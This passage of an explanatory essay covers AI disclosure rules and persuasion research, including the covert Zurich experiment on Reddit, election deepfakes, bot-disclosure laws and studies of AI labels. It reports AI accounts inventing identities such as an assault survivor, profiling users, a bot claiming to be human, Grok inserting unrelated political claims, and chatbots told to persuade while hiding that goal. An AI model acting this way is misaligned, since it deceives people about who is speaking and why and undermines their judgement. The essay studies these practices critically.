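Many comments described invented lives. Accounts posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, a former surrogate mother and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 comments from an archive that the moderators had released. The writer claimed an identity in the first person in 42.9%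 of them and appealed to experience in 64.7%. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier research finding that most human counterarguments on the forum make no claim to authority.

An invented assault fits the definition of a fabricated event because it never took place but was described on a forum where people expect others to speak as themselves. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against impersonation by saying things like "I am a sexual assault survivor". The accounts did not impersonate anyone in the narrower sense used above, because they did not take over a real survivor's identity.

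The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the team decided not to publish. It also quotes the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

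### Disclosing the AI, or removing it

If every account had announced that it was an AI, readers would not have believed the male survivor's story, because they know that software cannot be assaulted. But they would have had to infer that the story was false, since the notice would have disclosed only that the author was an AI. With a vaguer notice, such as "written with AI", many readers would probably have assumed that a real survivor had used a chatbot to find the words. A commenter that disclosed it was an AI could also invent an assault on somebody else, and the notice would not help readers to doubt that story.

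Iranian operatives have used invented people in a similar way. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that they used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place under the reporters' names. A reader told only that ChatGPT had written a story might still have thought that the reporter existed and the news was true.

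Suppose a student who had never been assaulted had written the survivor's comment himself, without AI. No rule about AI would apply to him. Readers who changed their minds because they trusted a survivor's experience would be just as deceived, and real survivors would have the same reason to resent the comment. People made up experiences long before chatbots existed. Some paid reviewers, for example, praised hotels they had never visited.

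Apart from any fabrication, hiding the AI is itself a wrong, which is easiest to see in comments without an invented life. In one that Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce, the AI defends Costco's roast chicken and says nothing about itself. A reader's only mistake might be thinking that a person wrote it. The comment still broke the forum's rules, and its readers gave their time to a debate they thought they were having with another member. People vary widely in how much they mind this. AI also made the deception easier, since a few researchers could play dozens of characters at once and profile the people they were arguing with.

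It would be useful to know how much of the accounts' success came from hiding the AI and how much from inventing lives. The effect of hiding the AI is the share of comments that win a delta when the AI is hidden minus the share when it is disclosed, under the same rules on invention. The effect of inventing lives is the share when the AI may invent them minus the share when it may not, with the same disclosure. Estimating both effects, and whether one depends on the other, requires four groups, one for each combination of disclosure and invention rules. The Zurich team's three conditions all fall within one of these groups.

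| | AI free to invent a life | AI barred from inventing a life |
|---|---|---|
| AI hidden | 9% to 18% won a delta | No data |
| AI disclosed | No data | No data |

The human commenters can't serve as the missing comparison, because they differed from the AI in skill, speed and much else, and some of them may have invented life stories too. Comparing the AI's comments with and without invented life stories wouldn't help either, because the software chose what to post. It may have invented a survivor mainly in debates where a survivor's story was likely to be persuasive.

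The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalized condition. If so, the tiny gap between the personalized and generic comments would hint that the inventions added little. But the archive doesn't include the condition each comment came from, so nobody outside the team can check. The estimates are also too rough to rule out a sizable effect, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 13% to 25% for personalized comments and from 12% to 23% for generic ones.

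Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that platforms cannot rely on disclosure alone and need independent audits of how AI systems build credibility. Their evidence shows how often the accounts claimed experience, but not how many people those claims persuaded.

### How much election deception uses AI

A rule about AI would have missed most of the fabricated events that people saw in 2024, though such a rule would cover most of the problem if AI made nearly all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice. Four of the other 39 were financial scams.

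They estimated that, for each deceptive case, making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. This included the cloned Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay home. One video in WIRED's list used a hired actor and no AI. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, which found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by misusing real footage, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the American election. Some of the most damaging stories needed no picture. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that AI did not drive the spread of the false claims about people eating pets.

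These figures count items, not how many people believed them. They are also two years old, and the tools have improved greatly since then. PolitiFact's report on the Talarico ads includes a comment that such falsehoods would once have needed "a full movie studio", which is hard to reconcile with a cost of a few hundred dollars.

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit during the week of Canada's April 2025 election. It flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. Nearly half of these were harmless or nonpolitical, and politically harmful ones received 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabricated scenes were rarer but drew more views than most other political fakes. The detector missed about a fifth of AI images in testing, so the true share was probably a little higher. The researchers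 did not count cheap fakes.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which pools the work of fact-checkers across Europe, publishes a more recent series. In June 2026, 210 of their 1,361 articles, or 15%, dealt with content that people had made or altered with AI (EDMO, 2026). The share was almost the same in December 2025, when EDMO called 252 articles out of 1,605 a record. About five in six fact checks therefore concerned something else. The series covers every topic, including a craze for AI videos of World Cup fans. Many of the remaining articles deal with written rumors, so AI's share of fake pictures and videos is probably higher than 15%.

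American campaigns have taken up AI much faster. In early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. Xinhua reports that the project had found 220 by October, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project calls this an undercount. It found the ads partly by following news coverage and searching for AI disclaimers, so it may have missed ads that hid their use of AI well. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, say that many of the ads had no AI disclosure.

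Unlike the Wesleyan figures, which measure the use of AI, other trackers count false claims however they were made. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had found 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by October 26. NewsGuard did not sort them by whether AI was involved. AI's part in election deception has almost certainly grown since 2024, but these counts cannot show whether it is now larger than that of ordinary editing.

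It is often impossible to tell which tool someone used. All 112 items in the study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues were false or misleading, but the fact-checkers were certain of AI involvement in only 33 and almost certain in another 13, about two in five in total. This is evidence against the argument that platforms should label AI because AI use is easier to establish than falsehood. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since fact-checkers seldom publish a check unless they can show that a claim is false. Still, these were professionals with detection tools that the public does not have, and they were often unsure whether AI was involved.

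### A platform rule that turned on the tool

Meta, which owns Facebook, once had a rule on manipulated video that depended on the tool used to make it, and a video of Biden showed the gap this left. In October 2022 Biden voted alongside his adult granddaughter, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest as she had instructed, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second version that repeated the moment of contact, so that he seemed to be groping her. The caption called him a "sick pedophile". Another user complained, but Meta left the video up.

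The complaint reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its decisions about content. In February 2024 the board agreed that the video broke no rule. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only videos that were made or altered with AI and showed people saying things they had not said. The Biden clip met neither condition, because it was edited without AI and showed him doing something he had not done. The board called the policy "incoherent" and said it should specify the harms to prevent instead of focusing on how people made the content.

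The board also accepted that the looping was obvious and that the average user was therefore unlikely to be fooled about whether the clip was authentic. But a viewer could notice the looping and still hold the false belief that mattered, which was that Biden had groped someone.

The board asked Meta to extend the policy to audio, invented actions as well as invented speech, and altered content "regardless of how it was created". It also wanted Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and instead label it as significantly altered and potentially misleading.

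In April 2024, Meta announced a policy that adopted some of this. It would stop removing videos merely because someone had manipulated them. It would label images, audio and video "Made with AI", soon renamed "AI info", when it detected technical markers of AI or users declared it. Meta could add a more prominent label to any digitally created or altered content that carried a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. So as of early 2025, the routine label still depended on the tool used, while the prominent label could apply whatever the tool but depended on Meta's judgment of the risk. In January 2025, Meta also announced that it would end its professional fact-checking program in the United States and rely on notes written by users. If an American had posted the looped Biden video after that, it would not have received the AI label, and unless Meta judged the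 risk high enough, any correction would have had to come from other users.

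## Laws that require bots to identify themselves

The labels on Facebook describe a picture or clip. For software that holds conversations, lawmakers have mostly turned to identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. California passed the first American law on online bots in 2018, two years after Russian operatives used fake accounts to interfere in a presidential election.

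### California's 2018 law

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if whoever uses the bot also means to deceive that person about the "content" of the messages, and does so to encourage a purchase or sale or to sway a vote in an election. It is therefore much narrower than the duty to disclose bots that people often describe. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

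Suppose an online mattress shop runs four automated chat accounts that differ in whether they admit to being bots and whether they tell customers the truth.

| | Gives accurate facts about the mattress | Claims falsely that the factory has burned down and stock is running out |
|---|---|---|
| Announces that it is a bot | No liability | No liability under section 17941, though other laws may apply |
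| Passes as a human | Probably no liability | Unlawful |

A customer who knows they are talking to a bot may still believe its invented story about a fire and buy in a panic. The law firm Cooley points out that disclosing the bot protects the shop only from liability under this section. Prosecutors could still use California's general law against unfair business practices, just as they could if a human salesman had invented the fire.

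A bot that passes as human but is otherwise honest probably does not violate the law, because it deceives customers only about who is talking. That depends on what the law means by "content". If the bot says that it has slept on the mattress it is selling for a year and its back no longer hurts, the false identity has become part of the sales pitch. A bot that merely calls itself Dave is a harder case, and no court seems to have decided it. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) warns that state attorneys general might treat an undisclosed bot as a deceptive practice under general consumer law, but doubts the merits of such claims.

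The section does not apply to people who lie without bots. Many of the Russian accounts of 2016 belonged to paid staff in St. Petersburg who wrote the posts themselves. *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* (Goldman, 2025) describes a lawsuit about a site where subscribers can pay to exchange messages with performers. The complaint concerned "professional chatters" hired to impersonate the performers and get subscribers to spend more, and the court dismissed it. A subscriber who unknowingly messages a chatter is as wrong about who is replying as one who unknowingly talks to a bot.

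It is unclear which websites the law covers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the law targets platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. But that figure comes from the law's definition of "online platform". The prohibition does not use that term and applies to communication "online".

Lawyers disagreed from the start about how hard the law would be to enforce. Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), another law firm, thought the need to prove intent and knowing deception would make cases harder. Cooley thought it might be enough to show that a company had used an undisclosed bot that people could reasonably take for a human. Such evidence would help prove that the company meant to hide the bot, but not that it meant to deceive anyone about the mattress.

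The section names no penalty, as ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019) pointed out. Prosecutors would have to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. They seem to have won no penalty for breaking the bot law in any reported case. This is hard to interpret, because companies may have obeyed the law or hidden their bots well, or prosecutors may have preferred to use ordinary fraud law.

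### Whether people will deal with a bot that identifies itself

A field experiment suggests that customers cared, at least in 2019, whether they were talking to a bot. Leaving alone a bot that hides what it is but is otherwise honest may therefore harm them. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia, who were randomly assigned highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%.

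The offer was the same, so the bot's identity was material to the decision to buy. A bot can therefore win sales because customers have a false belief about who is calling, even if everything it says about the product is true. But customers who knew they were talking to a bot also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same bot had performed as well as proficient workers. Some may have turned down an offer that suited them because of a prejudice about machines. The drop in sales does not separate the customers whom disclosure protected from those it put off for a bad reason.

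The drop was smaller when the bot identified itself later in the call, and among customers with more experience of AI. A law that requires disclosure at the start therefore costs sellers more than one that allows later disclosure, but it lets people decide whether to have the conversation.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar penalty in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when their partners knew they were playing a bot. Playing with a cooperative bot for longer did not remove the bias against bots.

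Later results are more mixed. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2022) found that when a service was important to customers, disclosure reduced their trust in the chatbot and so made them less likely to stay. But when the chatbot failed to solve their problem, disclosure made them more likely to stay, perhaps because they expected less of a machine.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,000 job applicants interviewed by a recruitment firm's human recruiters or its AI voice agents. Some applicants could choose, and 78% of them chose the AI. The experiment did not compare a disclosed AI with a hidden one, and a job applicant has more reason to go through with an interview than someone who gets an unexpected sales call has to stay on the line. Still, it is strong evidence that people are not generally unwilling to deal with machines. Whether they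 are dealing with a bot seems to matter to people in some situations and not in others, and it may matter less as they get used to AI.

### The attempt to widen California's law

In 2025 the California assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed a much broader rule. As amended that April, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required anyone using a bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to make sure it identified itself at the start and answered truthfully when asked whether it was human. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation without proving intent to deceive or any connection to a sale or an election. Both of the mattress shop's hidden bots would have broken this rule, but the disclosed bot that invented the fire would have complied.

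The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) defended the bill with examples of bots that posed as human. In one, WIRED reporters easily got a customer service bot from Bland AI to claim to be human during a mock call from a dermatology office. Another was Liv, a Meta chatbot whose Facebook profile presented it as a Black queer mother of two. Liv is a poor example of a bot posing as human because Meta had labeled the profile as AI, although the profile still described children who did not exist.

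EFF objected that a rule for all bots, not only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The committee replied that courts usually treat disclosure requirements more leniently than restrictions on speech, and that a bot could still discuss anything after identifying itself. It also argued that a chatbot composing its own sentences is further removed from human expression than a program that repeats a script. But it conceded that a person might tune a bot so closely to their own views that the rule would affect that person's speech.

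The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the Senate's judiciary committee approved it unanimously. In August the Senate's appropriations committee, which reviews the cost of bills, held it back, so the full Senate never voted on it. In September 2026 the legislature still described the 2018 rule as existing law.

### Article 50(1) of the AI Act

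The European Union has a rule much like the one that failed in California. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers, the bodies that supply AI systems, to design them so that people who directly interact with them are told they are dealing with AI. The rule applies whether or not anyone is selling something or intends to deceive. Providers that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

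The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rule. They describe its purpose as helping people make informed decisions, trust AI systems to the right degree and avoid relying on them too much. People must get the notice no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant". Providers must also make sure the system identifies itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

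The rule covers only direct interaction with AI. A customer service employee who uses AI to help write replies does not have to disclose this, because the customer is dealing with the employee. But the company cannot avoid the rule merely by having staff who could step in. If AI writes the reply, disclosure depends on whether a person properly reviewed and sent it, so two customers could receive identical messages and only one of them see a notice.

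Providers can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The exception covers a coding tool available only to professional developers, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game if the game leaves no doubt about what they are. It does not cover a chatbot open to the general public, because its users may include children or people who know little about AI. According to the guidelines, people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognize one.

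AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, often deal with people other than their users, and providers cannot always know in advance when this will happen. The Commission therefore says that an agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, and should disclose on whose behalf it is acting. A hotel clerk who takes a call from an agent would learn both that software is calling and who wants the room. The second disclosure goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which mentions only that people are interacting with AI.

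The Zurich team's secret accounts on Reddit might have escaped both laws. They sold nothing, so California's law could have applied only if their comments were meant to influence a vote. The AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human, in which researchers may leave participants uninformed about which is which.

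### Companion chatbots

People who download an AI companion usually know that it is software, but they can still become attached to it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in 1966. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but he later recalled that after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

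A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do so at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if it continues. Users presumably do not need the same information again three hours later, so the repeated notice makes more sense as an interruption. It might prompt someone to stop and call a friend, but it might also hurt a lonely person who has no one to call. The European Commission also expects reminders where people may become emotionally dependent on a system.

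California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the companion was human, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609*. Even if no one would be misled, operators must tell users they know to be minors that the companion is AI and, by default, remind them every three hours to take a break. Like New York's law, SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. It was the first such state law to let users sue, according to the National Law Review.

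A user in a crisis may already know that an AI companion is a machine, and may have confided in it for that reason. That person needs a safe response and a referral to human help, which a notice of identity does not provide.

California has since added more rules about how companion chatbots behave. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several child protection bills, including SB 1119, which amends SB 243 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, SB 1119 is the only American law that requires operators to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. It also sets a default limit on how long a child can chat. Only a parent can change certain default settings, according to Ashurst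 Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

A caller with a disputed debt may know that a chatbot is answering and still have no way to reach a person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026) calls the resulting loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 28, covers both disclosure and access to a person. Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026) explains that from January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not pass off customer service chatbots as human. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes, or arrange a prompt call or appointment.

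### Anonymity and the unmasking of human speakers

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo raised the best-known objections to bot disclosure in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They argued that enforcement could take away a speaker's anonymity, even though a notice that an account is automated does not name the person behind it. Suppose a woman writes under a pseudonym about corruption in her town, posting a hundred times a day, and an official reports her as an undisclosed bot. The easiest way for her to disprove the accusation is to reveal who she is. American law strongly protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), for example, the Supreme Court sided with a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax.

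One answer is to keep platforms from policing suspected bots. An early version of California's 2018 bill would have required them to investigate users' reports of undisclosed bots. Legislators removed this duty, and EFF thanked them for listening to its concerns. The woman would then have to defend herself only if a prosecutor took up the case, but fewer people would be looking for real bots.

The EU puts the duty to disclose on whoever supplies the system. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) observes that regulators can then check products on the market without finding out who uses them. This works well for companion apps and commercial chatbots, but less well when somebody builds a bot from freely available software and runs it from home, because the supplier and the user are then the same person.

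*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a technical answer, a credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing which person. It would let the woman refute the official without giving her name, but she would need to trust whoever issued it, and people without one might be treated as bots.

Lamo and Calo also argued that bot laws fit their aims poorly. Bots can inform, entertain and criticize, and a bot that posts earthquake warnings or nonsense poems deceives nobody in a way that matters. They urged lawmakers to target specific harms instead. California's 2018 law largely does this, so it does not cover a bot that describes its product truthfully but hides that it is a bot to make a sale. The 2019 sales calls are a good reason to require disclosure in sales, because knowing that the caller was a bot changed what customers did, but they are not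 a reason to require a notice on every poem.

The Commission's advice on AI agents could bring back the anonymity problem even when nobody has made an accusation. A tenant might use an agent to ask several landlords about the same flat under different names, to find out whether they discriminate. If the agent had to disclose whom it was acting for, the test would fail.

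## Whether knowing the source or purpose makes a message less persuasive

Customers of a financial company in Asia bought far less from a sales bot when it identified itself as a bot. Supporters of labels on AI-written political messages often hope that knowing an AI wrote an argument will similarly make readers harder to persuade. Researchers have tested this by comparing how much the same argument changes people's opinions with and without a disclosure.

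So far, learning that a message came from an AI has usually made little difference to people's opinions, with a notable exception on a health topic. Learning what the AI is trying to achieve has made more difference, though not in every experiment.

### Labels on written arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short text in favor of a policy, such as paying college athletes. They chose little-discussed policies on which few people had firm views. According to their 2025 preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the texts in June 2024, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

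Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and the texts moved them 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, and 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the text was or whether they would share it.

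Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, so they had not ignored the labels. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information about the author, but their opinions of the policy still ended up about the same.

The experiment cannot rule out that the AI label made the texts modestly less persuasive. Its 95% confidence intervals allow for a reduction of up to 1.7 points compared with no label and up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, and the latter would be nearly a third of the texts' total effect. Older participants moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a significant difference. The word "expert" may also have made the AI-labeled texts more persuasive, and a bare "AI-generated" notice would lack it.

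The texts relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can weigh without knowing who assembled them. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a label would reduce persuasion more when a message imitates a human's personal appeal. The invented survivor's story on Reddit was such a message. Labels also seem to affect pictures differently from arguments, since Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on AI-made images reduced belief in what the images implied.

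### Chatbots that people take for humans

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people who each believed a conspiracy theory or some other claim that most experts reject. GPT-4o used facts to argue against the belief over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other claims by about 5. These drops did not differ significantly between people told "AI" and people told "expert".

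Calling the AI an "expert" disguised it only weakly, because an expert need not be human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people who had talked to the "expert" wrote as though it was a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the participants who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people quit the "expert" group before finishing, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that those who quit had not changed their minds.

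In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) took more care to hide the AI and got a different result. Their 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes to the Covid vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some knew they were debating an AI, while others thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretense, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies in both groups from the same instructions. Belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among people who thought they were talking to a human. It barely changed in a control group that chatted about the fire department.

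Hidden AI authorship can therefore be material. The researchers had expected the AI label to make messages more persuasive because they thought people see machines as impartial. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion.

The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers dropped 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of their group, and people who are easy to fool may also be easy to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall would have been about 9 points, not much more than the 7-point fall for the declared AI. The replies were also deliberately written to sound human and less polite, which may have put people off when they came from an AI.

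Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because health matters more to people personally, and because attitudes toward chatbots may have become more negative since then. Personal stakes would also help explain the result of the sales calls, where customers had their own money to lose. Someone with no view on paying college athletes has less reason to care who is making the argument.

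The chatbot was arguing against conspiracy theories, so hiding that it was an AI probably made people's beliefs about Covid more accurate, though it misled them about who they were debating. A propagandist could use the same deception to spread those theories.

### Purpose as a third hidden fact

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Grok's users know it is an AI, so a notice of AI authorship would not have helped them. A notice of fabrication could have corrected false claims. But neither notice would reveal that a chatbot was quietly favoring accurate arguments for one side.

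Disclosing intent, which means telling people what a message or system is trying to make them think or do, would make a message less persuasive. It gives regulators a third possible target besides AI authorship and fabricated events. The doctors who read Wyeth's ghostwritten reviews could have benefited from this kind of disclosure. The EU's regulation on political advertising already requires advertisers to label political ads and name their sponsors, but it does not cover chatbots.

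Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the AI Act took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy from a list of 60 on which AI had been persuasive in earlier research. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that this was its goal.

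One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner about the AI throughout it. The remaining participants saw a longer card with the same badge and the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also included the position the chatbot would argue for and quotations from its instructions, including the order to keep the goal secret. A banner repeated the warning during the chat.

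On a scale from 0 to 100, attitudes moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when people also knew the purpose and instructions.

An ordinary significance test cannot show that a label has no effect, because a small or noisy experiment often misses a real one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat a difference of up to 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a range of plausible values from about −2 to +2. Because that whole range fell within their limits, they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points, but an effect of a point or so in either direction would still fit the data.

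Almost everyone in this experiment recognized the chatbot as an AI, even without a label. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterward that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The label gave people information they already had, so unsurprisingly it changed nothing. The experiment is good evidence about labels on chatbots that people recognize anyway, but it cannot show how a label would affect someone who mistakes a bot for a human, as in the Covid debates.

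The longer card gave people new information, and they used it to argue back. In their messages, 15.5% of people who saw the card explicitly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. The card appeared to make the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policies. People who saw it also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for them. The AI label alone did not change either opinion.

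It is harder to say whether the card left people better informed. An automated fact check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so participants were mostly discounting accurate evidence. Discounting it can be sensible, since a campaign may pick only the true facts that suit it, much as Mary did when she told John about Valentino's illness. But some people may have dismissed a good argument just because someone wanted them to accept it.

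The card disclosed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its instruction to maintain secrecy, so it is unclear which of these caused the effect. The secrecy instruction sounds sinister, unlike a plain statement of support for a policy. The effect may also fade if such cards become routine. Campaigns could write dishonest disclosures of intent, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

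### Why another warning about purpose changed little

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that warning people of an AI's purpose made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed conspiracy theories, to find out why conversations with an AI weaken such beliefs. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the standard version, GPT-4 argued with each participant over three rounds, and belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not clearly different from the standard version. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no clear difference either.

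The effect depended on the evidence. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people rather than persuade them, it reduced belief as much as the standard version did. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief, instead of a conversation, kept an estimated 79% of the effect.

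*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers first warned some participants that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed. The strongest warning, which included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from that party, reduced the change in belief by 28%. Participants who saw it also wrote and argued more. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the warning changed their view of its motives, not its identity.

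| | What the warning disclosed | Change in belief without the warning | Change with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's goal, its instructions and its order of secrecy | 13.1 points out of 100 (AI label only) | 6.3 points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | A bias against the participant's party | 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 | 0.86 points |
| Costello and colleagues | That the AI would try to change the participant's mind | 10.9 points out of 100 | 9.1 points |

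Low statistical power may explain part of the disagreement. Only 132 people received the warning in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, which could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. It could easily have missed a loss of a quarter or a third. But they put the probability that the warned group kept at least half the effect at 97% or more, so a loss as large as the one in Britain is unlikely.

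The warnings also differed in strength. Costello and colleagues added one sentence to the introduction, which still called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental". The British participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the card and then saw the banner throughout the chat. They also learned that the chatbot worked for a campaign and had been instructed to hide its goal. The American participants knew only that they were talking to an AI in an academic study, with no obvious stake in whether they believed in a conspiracy.

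The effect of knowing the source may also depend on the subject. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave can learn that the flag had a rod along its top edge, and it makes little difference who points this out. Judging a policy means weighing many facts, so it is more useful to know that a campaign chose which ones to present. No experiment has yet given the same warning on both kinds of question, so this explanation is a guess.

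Warnings about motive can mislead people. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward Republican sources, and told Republicans that it leaned toward Democratic ones. At least one of these warnings was false. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so the warnings made people more likely to hold on to a misconception.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

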